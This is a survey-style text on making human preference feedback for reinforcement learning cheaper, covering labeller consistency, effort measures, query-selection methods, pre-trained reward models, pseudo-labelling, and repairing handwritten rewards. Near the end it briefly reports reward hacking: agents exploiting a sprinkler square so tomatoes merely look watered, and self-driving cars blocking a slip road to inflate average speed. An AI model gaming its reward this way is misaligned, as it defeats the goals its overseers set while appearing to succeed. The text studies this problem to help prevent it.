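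A pairwise comparison gives people no way to explain why they picked one clip over the other. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call it "a very limited way to provide feedback". People look for ways around such limits. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated cook by rewarding its last action. Some rewarded an empty bowl the cook had not yet touched, to hint that it should pick the bowl up next.

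*A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports an experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz in which 82% of the questions human learners asked were about specific features, such as whether to keep an object at a certain angle. People also thought a robot seemed smartest when it asked this kind of question. With comparisons, someone who dislikes the angle has to convey that through many choices between clips that also differ in other ways.

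### How the burden returns as wrong answers

Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki argue in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (2019) that questions chosen only to help the learner can slow teachers down or cause them to make more mistakes. Either effect partly offsets the benefit of asking fewer questions.

Lyu and colleagues measured how reliably people compare robot videos by showing them ten of their earlier pairs a second time. People using the ordinary screen gave the same answer 79% of the time. A second group used software that let them jump to key moments, pointed out unusual features of each video, and prompted them to rest when they contradicted themselves. This group gave the same answer 89% of the time but took 16 seconds per pair instead of 12.

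A rough calculation shows what this is worth. If every answer has the same independent chance e of being a slip, two answers to one pair agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 79% with the ordinary screen then corresponds to an error rate of about 12%, and 89% with the improved one to about 6%. On evenly balanced pairs, each answer gives at most 0.47 bits with the ordinary screen and 0.68 with the improved one. Matching the information in 1,400 perfect answers would therefore take about 2,960 and 2,060 answers, respectively. Either number takes between 9 and 10 hours to collect, so the improved screen saves about 900 answers but hardly any time, although its users also found the work less boring.

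These figures depend on simplifying assumptions. People could also declare a tie, and they make more mistakes on near-ties than on clear pairs. The software chose a different order for the second group's pairs, so easier pairs may account for some of the improvement. People can also be consistently wrong, since someone who overlooks a collision twice gives the same wrong answer both times. One participant in the smaller study missed a can hitting the table.

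People don't reliably notice when their answers are poor. The consistency of labellers' answers clearly differed between the ordinary screen and the improved one, but the difference in their self-rated confidence (4.81 out of 7 versus 5.29) was not statistically significant. Asking labellers how sure they feel is therefore a weak check on quality.

It is harder to show that tiredness causes the errors. Participants reported mental fatigue, but the consistency scores cover whole sessions, so they can't show whether consistency fell from the first pairs to the last. Participants answered faster as they went on. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign of growing familiarity, but people who have stopped looking carefully would also speed up.

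Some inconsistency comes from people learning about the robot as they answer. One participant thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, because it wouldn't be able to pick the can up again. After seeing the robot pick up a fallen can, he cared less about collisions. His early and late answers followed different rules, and the reward model would have to fit both.

Labellers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Each of the 12 people in the smaller study prioritised either safety or efficiency. Given a fast, careless video and a slow, careful one, the two groups would choose differently. A team that adds more labellers without telling them which goal matters more will get a reward model that averages the two. One sentence in the instructions could prevent that with less work than collecting thousands of extra labels.

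### Seconds, effort ratings and interaction units

Researchers who compare different kinds of answers need a common measure of the effort each kind takes. Otherwise, a method that needs 10 rankings appears to take less effort than one that needs 20 comparisons, even if each ranking takes much longer.

Chen and colleagues measure human effort in "interaction units". A comparison counts as 1 unit. Their own method counts as 2, because the person picks a target or a strict limit to change and then decides how far to move it. A ranking counts as 1 unit for every option shown. To check these values, they timed 21 online workers who were choosing AI-generated magazine covers for realism and vivid colour. The workers also rated the mental effort of each method from 1 to 5.

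| Kind of answer | Assigned units | Measured seconds | Time relative to a comparison | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two options | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Moving a target or limit | 2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Ranking all the options | One per option | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.25 |
| Ranking only some of them | One per option | 16.7 | 6.0 | 3.00 |

The simulations had assigned too little effort to moving a target or limit. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated two of them with effort values based on the measured times, rounding the ratios to 3, 4 and 5, and their method still performed best. Ranking only some of the options took longest, probably because people first had to decide which ones to rank. The times varied widely, and the standard deviation for a full ranking was 12.3 seconds, more than the average.

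Which type of question is best depends on whether you measure time or effort. A full ranking took four times as long as a comparison, yet workers rated it the least demanding type of question. An employer who pays by the hour would care about time, but someone designing a home robot might care more about effort, because a user who finds the questions tiring can stop answering.

Interaction units are convenient in simulations, where there is no human to time, but they assume every comparison takes the same effort, while measured times range from 2.8 to 44 seconds. The ratios from still images also may not apply to video, because someone ranking four clips has to watch all four. A fixed value per comparison also ignores how long the person has been working. Metz and colleagues include the person's exhaustion in their description of the context for feedback, which would allow the thousandth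 answer to count as more effort than the first.

Effort is hard to measure, even in person. Koppol and colleagues asked participants to rate their effort and to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when they are mentally busy. In a second task, about captions for photographs, people rated marking the relevant part of a picture as the hardest method but reacted fastest while doing it. The researchers suspect that the method's slow pace gave people more chances to look at the circle.

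Repeated pairs measure how often people contradict themselves, which is more useful to a project than either of these. Lyu and colleagues gave each person ten repeats, about 9% of that person's answers. Ten are too few to judge one labeller, since a single changed answer moves the score by 10 percentage points. Pooled over 21 people, they give 210 checks, enough to estimate a group's consistency to within about 6 percentage points.

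## Choosing which clips to show, and when

A comparison takes a person the same few seconds whether or not the answer improves the reward model. How much the answer helps depends on how long the clips are, when in training the person sees them, and how the software pairs them. Most research has focused on pairing, but there is stronger experimental evidence for the benefits of good timing.

### Clip length

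In 2017, Christiano and colleagues' rule was to use the shortest clips for which judging time grows in proportion to clip length. This gave 1.5-second clips on the robot tasks. A simple calculation shows why the rule makes sense.

Suppose a person takes 3 seconds to compare two clips of up to 1.5 seconds each, and for longer clips the time grows in proportion to their length. In an hour, that person can judge 1,200 pairs of half-second clips, 1,200 pairs of 1.5-second clips, or 600 pairs of 3-second clips. The 1.5-second clips are more useful than the half-second ones because they show more in the same judging time. They are also more useful than the 3-second ones, because longer clips provide more information per clip but less per frame, so doubling the length doubles the judging time without doubling the benefit.

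The best clip length depends on the task. Longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context, and even 1.7-second clips may have been too short for Q\*bert. A team can find a suitable length by timing a few labellers on clips of several lengths.

Lee and colleagues tested clip length in PEBBLE on the four-legged Quadruped and found that longer clips worked better than single steps. They think longer clips give the reward model more context. But a scripted labeller gave the answers instantly, so the test can't show at what length the extra time a person spends watching would outweigh the benefit.

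### When to ask

The Pong agent that rallied endlessly without scoring got all 5,000 of its labels at the start of training. That is nearly as many as the usual 5,500, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues blame the change in the agent's behaviour during training, which meant that the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

In Pong, the reward model probably learned a lot about missing and very little about winning from the early clips, because an untrained agent misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point. The agent probably then learned to return every ball by training on this partial reward, which barely distinguished a rally that wins the point from one that goes on forever. More labels on the early clips wouldn't have helped, since those clips hardly ever showed a winning shot.

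Waiting until the agent is competent isn't possible either, because it needs a reward model to become competent. The 2017 schedule therefore collected many labels early and fewer later. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels (175 of 700) came from the untrained agent. After T steps of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The labelling rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million steps, a third after 4 million and a sixth after 10 million. On Atari, the first 500 labels were for clips of the untrained agent, and the rate then dropped every 5 million frames in a run of 50 million. If it dropped to a half, a third and so on down to a tenth, about 1,700 of the remaining 5,000 labels came in the first tenth of training and about 170 in the last tenth.

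For the Atari agents, the software also trained the reward model on the first labels for 200 passes before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk that the agent would settle irreversibly into a bad policy. Later, the limit of 3,000 stored labels ensured that answers about the agent's new behaviour carried enough weight. The schedule was harder to keep with people, and progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor didn't follow it.

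Later methods collect labels at regular intervals. For robot arms, PEBBLE collected 64 labels every 2,400 steps, or 128 every 4,800 on the two tasks with the largest label budgets. Nabail and colleagues collected between 12 and 50 every 2,500 steps in runs of a million steps. At that pace, the labels run out about a tenth of the way through training for closing a door and about halfway through for hammering. The agents often kept succeeding after the labels ran out, so people may be able to stop labelling early if the agent's behaviour is no longer changing much.

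### Random pairs, disagreement and near-even predictions

The simplest way to form a pair is to draw two stored clips at random. This needs no calculation and doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, but it wastes human comparisons on pairs for which the model can already predict the answer.

Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid such pairs through disagreement sampling. Their software drew ten times as many random pairs as it needed, and each of their three reward models predicted the chance that a person would prefer the first clip. The software then showed people the tenth of the pairs for which the three predictions had the highest variance.

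PEBBLE's default, entropy sampling, picks pairs with near-even predictions. It can choose very different pairs from disagreement sampling. If all three models predict 50%, entropy sampling gives the pair the highest possible priority and disagreement sampling gives it the lowest.

Ideally, the software would choose the pair whose answer is expected to improve the agent most. Lee and colleagues explain that calculating the expected improvement is infeasible because it requires averaging over every trajectory the retrained agent might produce. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude approximation.

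### Why the best question on paper can be unanswerable

When the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, the software can keep a large sample of possible reward functions and update the whole sample after each answer, which is better than comparing three neural networks. Bıyık and colleagues compared two ways of choosing questions in this setting, volume removal and information gain.

Volume removal starts by giving every candidate reward function an equal share of belief. After each answer, the software multiplies each candidate's share by the probability of that answer if that candidate were the true reward function. The total drop in the shares is the volume removed, and the software asks the question with the largest expected drop.

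Two identical clips achieve the largest possible loss. To see why, let p be the probability that the person picks the first clip, averaged over all the candidates. If the person picks the first clip, the answer removes 1 − p of the volume, and if they pick the second, it removes p. The first answer has probability p and the second has probability 1 − p, so

$$\text{expected volume removed} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

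This is never more than one half, and it equals one half when p is 50%. With two identical clips, every candidate predicts 50%, so p is 50% and the pair reaches the maximum. But the answer is worthless, because it halves every candidate's share, and the shares return to their previous values once the software rescales them to add up to 1.

Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the best pair tends to get stuck before it reaches this maximum, often at pairs that do contain information.

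The problem also appears when the clips are slightly different. Suppose a household robot can reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and its software has no information about which speed its owner prefers. Nobody can see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, even though an accurate answer about which is better would rule out half the range.

Asking someone to choose between 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range of preferred speeds at 5, just as asking about 4.9 and 5.1 does, and volume removal gives both questions the same score. But suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second between the robot's speed and the preferred one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers 3 metres per second picks 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time, but picks 2 over 8 in 98% of cases. Averaged over all preferred speeds, the question about 4.9 and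 5.1 gives about 0.007 bits of information, while the one about 2 and 8 gives about 0.76, roughly a hundred times as much.

The next table applies the rules to four pairs of clips, using three equally weighted candidate reward functions. "Spread" is the standard deviation of their predictions, and disagreement sampling favours pairs with a high spread.

| Predicted chance that the first clip wins | Volume removed | Spread | Information gain |
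|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.35 bits |
| 98%, 98%, 40% | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 bits |
| 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.04 | 0 | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the useless pair in the first row the same score as the best pair in the second. Entropy sampling does the same when it uses the average prediction, because both methods depend only on how close that average is to 50%. Disagreement sampling and information gain both reject the first pair, as well as the last, where the answer is predictable.

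To use information gain, the software calculates it for every pair in a large set and asks about the pair with the highest value. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues searched 500,000 random pairs for each question. The calculation takes about as long as volume removal. The software plans only one question ahead, but the researchers prove that, if sampling errors are ignored, its questions provide at least 63% of the information in the best possible series of the same length. Asking three times as many questions provides at least 95% of the information in that best series.

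### What happened when people answered the questions

Bıyık and colleagues first simulated 100 people with random preferences on each of four tasks: a simple mathematical system, a car, a robot that throws objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four, with or without an "about equal" button. The simulated people also gave far fewer wrong answers to information gain's questions, especially early on. But random pairs led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so much of the gap comes from how hard volume removal's questions are.

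The researchers then recruited 15 people for the car and throwing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After every question, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose. They rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant for the car and the throwing robot.

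Finally, people compared the behaviour that each method had learned for the car and the throwing robot. They significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05). This test left out the Fetch robot because finding its best trajectory would have taken too much computation. The study shows that questions that are easier to answer can also be more informative, but it didn't test random pairs, so it doesn't measure how much either method improves on random selection.

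### Aiming questions at what earlier teaching missed

Information gain depends on the probability the software assigns to each possible reward function before the first question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that begin with human demonstrations. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright and well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person. The demonstrations would then wrongly suggest that distance from people matters little. If the software relies on them, it has to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

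The method sorts the features into three groups: those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its estimates for the second, and assumes that the weights in the third are near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so choosing pairs by information gain automatically favors pairs that differ in them. The software can also show a message asking the person to focus on those features.

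The simulations used a robot arm carrying either coffee or a kitchen utensil, with ten demonstrations, four relevant features and four distracting objects. Merker and colleagues compared the new starting beliefs with ordinary information gain, which treats the demonstrations as reliable. With the new beliefs, the learned reward was on average 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, across 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the kitchen scene, when the poorly taught features were the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

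The messages did less well in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the results peaked after a few questions and then declined. A simulated person who considers only the neglected feature gives no information about how to balance it against the others, so the software eventually gives it too much weight.

The messages helped considerably with real people. In a study, 12 participants each taught the coffee task under four conditions: with neither the new starting beliefs nor the messages, with each alone, and with both. Each condition included two versions of the task, one with the laptop neglected and one with the person neglected. Each version had ten questions, so each participant made 80 comparisons. Both the new beliefs and the messages improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002).

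The simulated person took every feature into account even without a message, so directing their attention could only remove information. Real people can't track four features at once in two videos, which probably explains why their results differed from the simulations. Ten questions may also have been too few for the later decline to appear.

The messages made questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced overall workload, as measured by the NASA questionnaire (p = 0.002). The new beliefs alone had no effect on workload. Participants didn't clearly prefer the messages, though. The average ranks of the four conditions ran from 2.08 to 3.00, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant "liked balancing" the features without help, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the message named.

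These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers told participants what the robot should do, so the study measured how well people could convey an assigned goal rather than their own wishes. They also gave the software the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, where the software had to work out the list itself, it sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one. It then discarded good information and started from a worse position.

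### When informative pairs don't help

The benefits are much less certain with neural networks and thousands of labels. Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling did worse than random sampling on some tasks. Lee and colleagues compared random, disagreement and entropy sampling in PEBBLE. The two selective methods beat random sampling on Quadruped and generally on the harder robot-arm tasks, but they gave no extra benefit on Walker or Cheetah and made little difference on the drawer-closing and window-opening tasks.

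These tests used scripted labellers, which can tell any two clips apart, so human confusion can't explain the poor results. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the selected clips often don't help because they show behaviour that the current agent no longer produces. In their illustration, a robot is trying to learn to pick up blocks but gets a comparison about not hurting people. The answer improves the reward model overall but doesn't help the robot learn to pick up blocks.

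They demonstrated the problem with an agent that had to cross a square area as quickly as possible. They ran PEBBLE with random pairs and with disagreement sampling, and plotted the chosen clips alongside the places the agent was visiting at the time. Both methods often chose clips from places it wasn't visiting. The agent learned considerably faster when the clips came only from recent trajectories.

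This is a milder form of the Pong problem. Labels collected throughout training can still describe old behaviour if the software picks clips from all the stored experience. An existing program such as B-Pref can be fixed by shrinking the store it draws pairs from, so that it holds only the latest trajectories. Hu and colleagues also made the agent train more often on its recent experience, where the new labels apply. The full method takes about 20 lines of code, and they report that it needs substantially fewer labels and agent steps on both walking and robot-arm tasks.

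Hu and colleagues tested whether it helps to include some questions about older clips, which might reveal better behaviour that the agent has stopped trying. On walking and running tasks, they drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from all the stored experience, and performance fell in both cases. For a team with a limited budget of human answers, restricting the choice to recent clips is therefore an easy first step, and it works even with random pairing.

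### Choosing many pairs at once

Careful selection can also keep the person waiting while the software updates its estimate of the reward function after each answer and searches for the next pair. Because each question depends on the previous answer, several people can't share the work. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) choose questions in batches, usually of ten, and update the estimate after all the answers in a batch have arrived.

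Taking the ten pairs with the highest information gain is a poor way to build a batch, because nearly identical pairs can all rank high, yet once a person has answered one, the others add little. Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible, since even after narrowing the candidates to 200 pairs, there are about 22 million billion ways to choose ten.

Biyik and colleagues therefore use shortcuts that balance information against variety. One divides the candidate pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each. Another repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the less informative of the two, until ten remain.

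The method that learned best in their experiments uses a determinantal point process, a way of assigning probabilities to sets that favours variety. For a batch of two questions with information gains q₁ and q₂, and a similarity s between 0 and 1, the score in its simplest form is

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

Two questions that each provide 0.6 bits of information and have a similarity of 0.95 score 0.013 as a pair. Replacing one with a question that provides 0.5 bits, but has a similarity of only 0.2 to the other, raises the score to 0.086. The software builds the batch by adding whichever question raises the score most.

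Larger batches mean less waiting but more questions in total, because every question in a batch is chosen before any of them is answered. When the labeler is a clinician whose time is expensive, the extra questions might cost more than the waiting. With ten contractors working in parallel, batching is the only practical choice.

Batches may also help explain why disagreement sampling works less well than expected. Each PEBBLE session is a large batch too, and if the software just takes the pairs with the most disagreement, many of them could be near-copies of each other. Random pairs are each less informative, but more varied as a group.

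### Where selection has paid off with neural networks

Nabail and colleagues provide the most recent evidence that choosing which clips to compare can help on difficult tasks. For each candidate pair, their UBP2 method adds the reward models' average predicted probability that the first clip wins to the standard deviation of those predictions. It ranks pairs from all the agent's stored experience and selects the highest-scoring ones for labelling. The aim is to collect labels on promising behaviour where the reward models' predictions still differ.

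Switching off this rule alone lowered the average success rate over ten robot-arm tasks from 76.1% to 69.3%. The rate fell on every task, from 97.8% to 96.0% for closing a door and from 36.4% to 11.2% for Sweep Into. The comparison used five runs per task, and the results on Sweep Into varied a lot between runs, so the size of that drop is uncertain. The pattern still agrees with PEBBLE's finding that random pairs are enough when a task is easy.

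The rule also beat disagreement and entropy sampling on the hard tasks where the researchers compared them. With entropy sampling, the average success rate at opening a door was 0.1%. This may be because entropy sampling can waste questions on clips that barely differ, which is the weakness given in the table above.

Yet the UBP2 rule measures information poorly. It gives the fourth pair in the table a score of 0.98, although the answer is almost certain, and gives the second pair, which has the highest information gain, only 0.83. If the rule works, it is probably because it concentrates labels on clips that the reward models rate highly, which show the kind of behaviour that training steers the agent towards.

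That would also reduce the apparent conflict with Hu and colleagues, who found that drawing pairs from all the stored experience did harm. Both methods may work because they collect labels on situations the agent is in or will soon reach. Hu and colleagues choose recent clips, while Nabail and colleagues choose promising ones. Nabail and colleagues didn't compare their rule with choosing recent clips, and a scripted labeller answered all their questions. A team working with people would have to check that the chosen pairs are also easy to judge, for example by counting how often labellers press "can't tell".

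## Needing fewer human labels by using other data and AI labellers

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, however well the software chooses the clips. To ask people far fewer questions, researchers need other sources of information about the reward, such as comparisons from other tasks, clips that nobody has judged, an existing reward function, or an AI model that answers in a person's place. These sources all reduce the number of human answers needed about the new task, but they have drawbacks that the label count doesn't include.

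### Starting from a reward model trained on other tasks

To open a window, a drawer or a door, a robot arm has to reach a handle and move it. A reward model that starts from random weights must learn this from human answers for each task. The method in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* learns it in advance from scripted comparisons on ten other Meta-World tasks.

Simply pooling the ten tasks would give a compromise that suits none of them well. Hejna and Sadigh instead use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that a little further training can turn into a good reward model for any one of the tasks. For each task i, the software takes a trial step that adjusts the weights ψ to fit that task's comparisons better. It then measures the loss after the step and changes the starting weights to make those after-step losses smaller:

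$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L_i(\psi)\big)$$

Here Lᵢ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the comparisons for task i, α is the size of the trial step and β is the size of the actual change.

On a new task, the method fits the pre-trained weights to the new answers. Whenever more answers arrive, it starts again from the pre-trained weights and fits them to all the answers collected so far. A version that continued from its latest weights generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

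The researchers tested six new tasks with a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets: 200 scripted labels for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for Sweep Into. On every task except pressing a button, the agent eventually did as well as one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same small budgets.

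The saving depends on the 1.5 million scripted comparisons used in pre-training. A person taking 4 seconds per comparison would need about 1,670 hours to supply them. Opening a drawer took 1,000 labels instead of 20,000, so a team that had to pay people for the pre-training labels would break even only after about 79 tasks with the same saving. If the earlier tasks have trained agents but no reward functions, Hejna and Sadigh suggest marking the behaviour of the agent trained for a task as better than that of agents trained for other tasks. However, their experiments used only scripted labels.

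A human expert who knew both the tasks and this kind of learning also tested the method, giving 64 answers per agent for closing a window and 100 per agent for closing a door. The expert trained four agents at once, two with this method and two with PEBBLE. The window session took about 45 minutes for 256 answers, or 10.5 seconds each including waiting time. PEBBLE failed completely on the window. It made some progress on the door, probably because an arm can shut a door by slamming into it. The pre-trained reward model gave more reward for grasping the handle first, which this task didn't require.

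Pre-training also made the questions easier for the expert to answer. On both arm tasks, the expert skipped fewer pairs and agreed with the true reward more often than when training PEBBLE. With the pre-trained reward model, the arm moves towards objects early on, so one clip might show a closed window and the other an open one. PEBBLE's clips showed two slightly different arm positions.

The results on a real robot were weaker. Hejna and Sadigh trained agents in simulation and transferred them to a Franka Panda arm, which had to reach a target or push a block to one. With their method, the arm stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 cm from two reaching targets, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm with PEBBLE. It left the block an average of 18.8 and 5.6 cm from two other targets, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm. But success meant getting within 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing, so the average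 distance was too large for all four targets. Hejna and Sadigh also expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a task very different from the earlier ones.

### Labelling clips that no person has judged

Pseudo-labels are answers that a program fills in for pairs of clips that no person has compared. In SURF, a method from 2022, the reward model predicts which clip would win, and the prediction is kept as a label if the model gives it a high enough probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a threshold of 99% requires one clip's total reward to exceed the other's by 4.6.

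A confident reward model can still be wrong. If it has wrongly learned from the first few answers that leaning forward is good, it will label thousands of pairs that way and then train on those labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested SURF with only ten labels and fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. SURF raised a robot arm's success at opening a door from 36.8% to 74.4%, but on one Hopper dataset it lowered the score from 36.5 to 9.3, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

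Their own method, VOTP, makes its pseudo-labels using a video model that another team trained on clips of everyday human activities. The model turns each clip into a list of numbers, and clips that look alike get similar lists. VOTP then gives an unjudged pair the same answer as the judged pairs it resembles.

Suppose a person prefers clip G, in which a drawer opens, to clip B, in which the arm misses the handle. Nobody has judged clips X and Y. The distances between the clips' lists of numbers are as follows.

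| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| G (preferred) | 1 | 4 |
| B (rejected) | 5 | 2 |

VOTP matches the clips by optimal transport, which moves weight from one set to another so that the total of weight times distance is as small as possible. G and B each hold a weight of 0.5, and X and Y must each receive 0.5. Sending G's weight to X and B's to Y gives a total of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, while the opposite matching gives 4.5. VOTP therefore matches X with G, the preferred clip, and Y with B, the rejected one.

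Writing m for the weight moved between two clips, the score for "X is better" is

$$\frac{m_{GX}\, m_{BY} - m_{GY}\, m_{BX}}{0.25}$$

where 0.25 is the largest value the top line can take. The exact matching gives a score of 1. In practice, VOTP uses a faster solver that spreads the weight out. If it moves 0.4 along each of the cheap routes and 0.1 along each of the expensive ones, the score is (0.16 − 0.01)/0.25 = 0.6. With ten judged pairs, VOTP adds up a term like this for each of them. It discards any pair that scores too close to zero, with cut-offs between 0.15 and 0.45 in the simulated experiments.

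Luu and colleagues used ten human labels to generate pseudo-labels for 10,000 pairs of clips of simulated walking and hopping robots and 50,000 pairs for robot arms. Ten binary answers carry at most ten bits of information about what the person wants. The rest of the information in the pseudo-labels comes from the assumption that clips with similar representations in the video model should get the same judgement.

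The next table gives success rates on the robot-arm tasks. The first column of results is for the same learning algorithm with every reward set to zero, which roughly amounts to copying the recorded behaviour.

| Task | All rewards zero | Ten labels alone | SURF | VOTP | True reward | Correct VOTP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 59.6% | 36.8% | 74.4% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 93.1% |
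| Opening a drawer | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.6% | 71.2% | 83.2% | 97.4% |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4% | 15.2% | 23.2% | 57.6% | 56.0% | 95.2% |
| Sweep Into | 46.6% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 57.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

VOTP beats training on ten labels alone by 22 to 47 percentage points, but that comparison overstates its benefit, because ten labels alone did worse than no reward at all on every task. Compared with zero rewards, the gain is 10 to 24 points. That is still substantial, and Luu and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model needed around 1,000 labels on arm tasks to match the true reward. LiRE, a 2024 method that builds a ranked list from its answers, gets more out of ten labels without pseudo-labels. It equalled VOTP on the door task and beat it on Sweep Into, with 64.0%. VOTP's clearest advantage over LiRE was on sliding a plate.

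VOTP should work worst on clips that look alike but differ in what matters, such as a gripper that holds a handle and one that rests just beside it. Suppose G is 3.0 from X and 3.3 from Y, while B is 3.3 from X and 3.0 from Y. With the same solver as before, the score falls from 0.6 to about 0.07. VOTP discards the pair, so the reward model gets no pseudo-labels about the distinction it needs to learn. The result is worse when something irrelevant, such as the height of the arm, makes the bad clip look more like G. The score can then be high and the label wrong. Every similar pair gets the same wrong label, so adding pairs reinforces the error.

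Luu and colleagues tested only the reverse case, in which clips look different but mean the same. When they changed the lighting, textures and background, average success on the door and drawer tasks stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% without the changes. The low accuracy on Sweep Into may be an example of the harmful case, though the researchers don't give a cause. The arm has to sweep a small puck into a hole, and the picture changes little when the puck goes in. The wrong labels did little measurable damage on this task, since correct labels for all the pairs gave 59.0% success, compared with 57.6% for VOTP.

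Scripts supplied the ten labels in nearly all these tests. When four people without a robotics background labelled the arm tasks instead, success changed by less than 2 points. With human labels on one walking dataset, the score fell from 108 to 91, below the 101 the algorithm reached with all rewards set to zero.

A real robot arm trained with VOTP lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts after five human labels and opened a drawer in 7 of 10 after ten. Without pseudo-labels, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at each task. Ten comparisons take a couple of minutes, but someone first had to record each task 40 to 50 times, steering the arm by keyboard. A team without such recordings would spend far more time making them than labelling.

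### What "zero-shot" means when labels come from another task

Matching can also transfer labels from one task to another. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call their method "zero-shot" because people label nothing for the new task. However, the researchers collected 100 human labels for each source task and normally used two or three source tasks, so the first new task relies on 200 or 300 human labels. Later tasks can reuse those labels, so "zero" refers only to the additional labels each new task needs.

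PrefO2O first encodes each source clip as a short list of numbers and, for each pair of clips, takes the difference between the two lists. It then trains a network to compress these differences so that pairs from different tasks mix together, while pairs with different labels stay apart. It also trains a reward model on the source labels as a starting point for the new task.

On the new task, the agent produces new clips, and each unjudged pair gets its label from a weighted vote among the source pairs it matches. The label's weight in the loss reflects its estimated reliability. For example, if 70% of the vote favours the left clip, and the compression network reconstructs the pair about as accurately as an average source pair, the label gets a weight of 0.7 × e⁻¹, or about 0.26. The weight would be lower for a less familiar pair, which the network reconstructs less accurately.

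In simulation, PrefO2O matched or beat agents trained on scripted labels from the new task itself. When the source labels came from a different robot, its success rate fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical Kinova arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and placed an object in a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an older method that matches raw movements instead of compressed ones, stacked cubes in 2 attempts and placed the object in 1. These rates are uncertain because each comes from only ten attempts. For example, 7 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

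PrefO2O also did much better than Hejna and Sadigh's method, but that comparison isn't informative because the older method had about a five-thousandth of its intended pre-training data and was unlikely to work. Wang and colleagues pre-trained it on the same few hundred source labels and gave it 100 human labels on the new task. They write that its original pre-training used roughly ten thousand labels, but it used 1.5 million.

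A more basic limit is that the method has no human answers about the new task. Its pseudo-labels depend only on the source labels and the new clips, so identical clips get identical labels whether the owner wants a door opened or left shut. The method works when the new goal resembles the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found that its learned preferences most closely tracked progress towards an object, then the directness of the path, then the smoothness of the motion. These are reasonable defaults for handling objects, but someone who wants the arm to avoid a particular object would still have to say so. The researchers describe preferences absent from all the source tasks as an open problem.

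### Correcting a reward function that someone has already written

A handwritten reward function is often roughly right. The formula for the backflip, for example, did produce flips. Starting again from comparisons throws that work away. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction g, which it adds at every step:

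$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks in which agents trained on the written reward behave very badly. In a small grid world, an agent should water tomatoes, but its reward counts tomatoes that look watered. One square holds a sprinkler that makes them all look watered, so the agent stays there. In a traffic task, the reward is the average speed of the vehicles, and self-driving cars learn to block a slip road so that nobody can join the motorway and slow the traffic. The other two tasks involve insulin doses and pandemic lockdowns.

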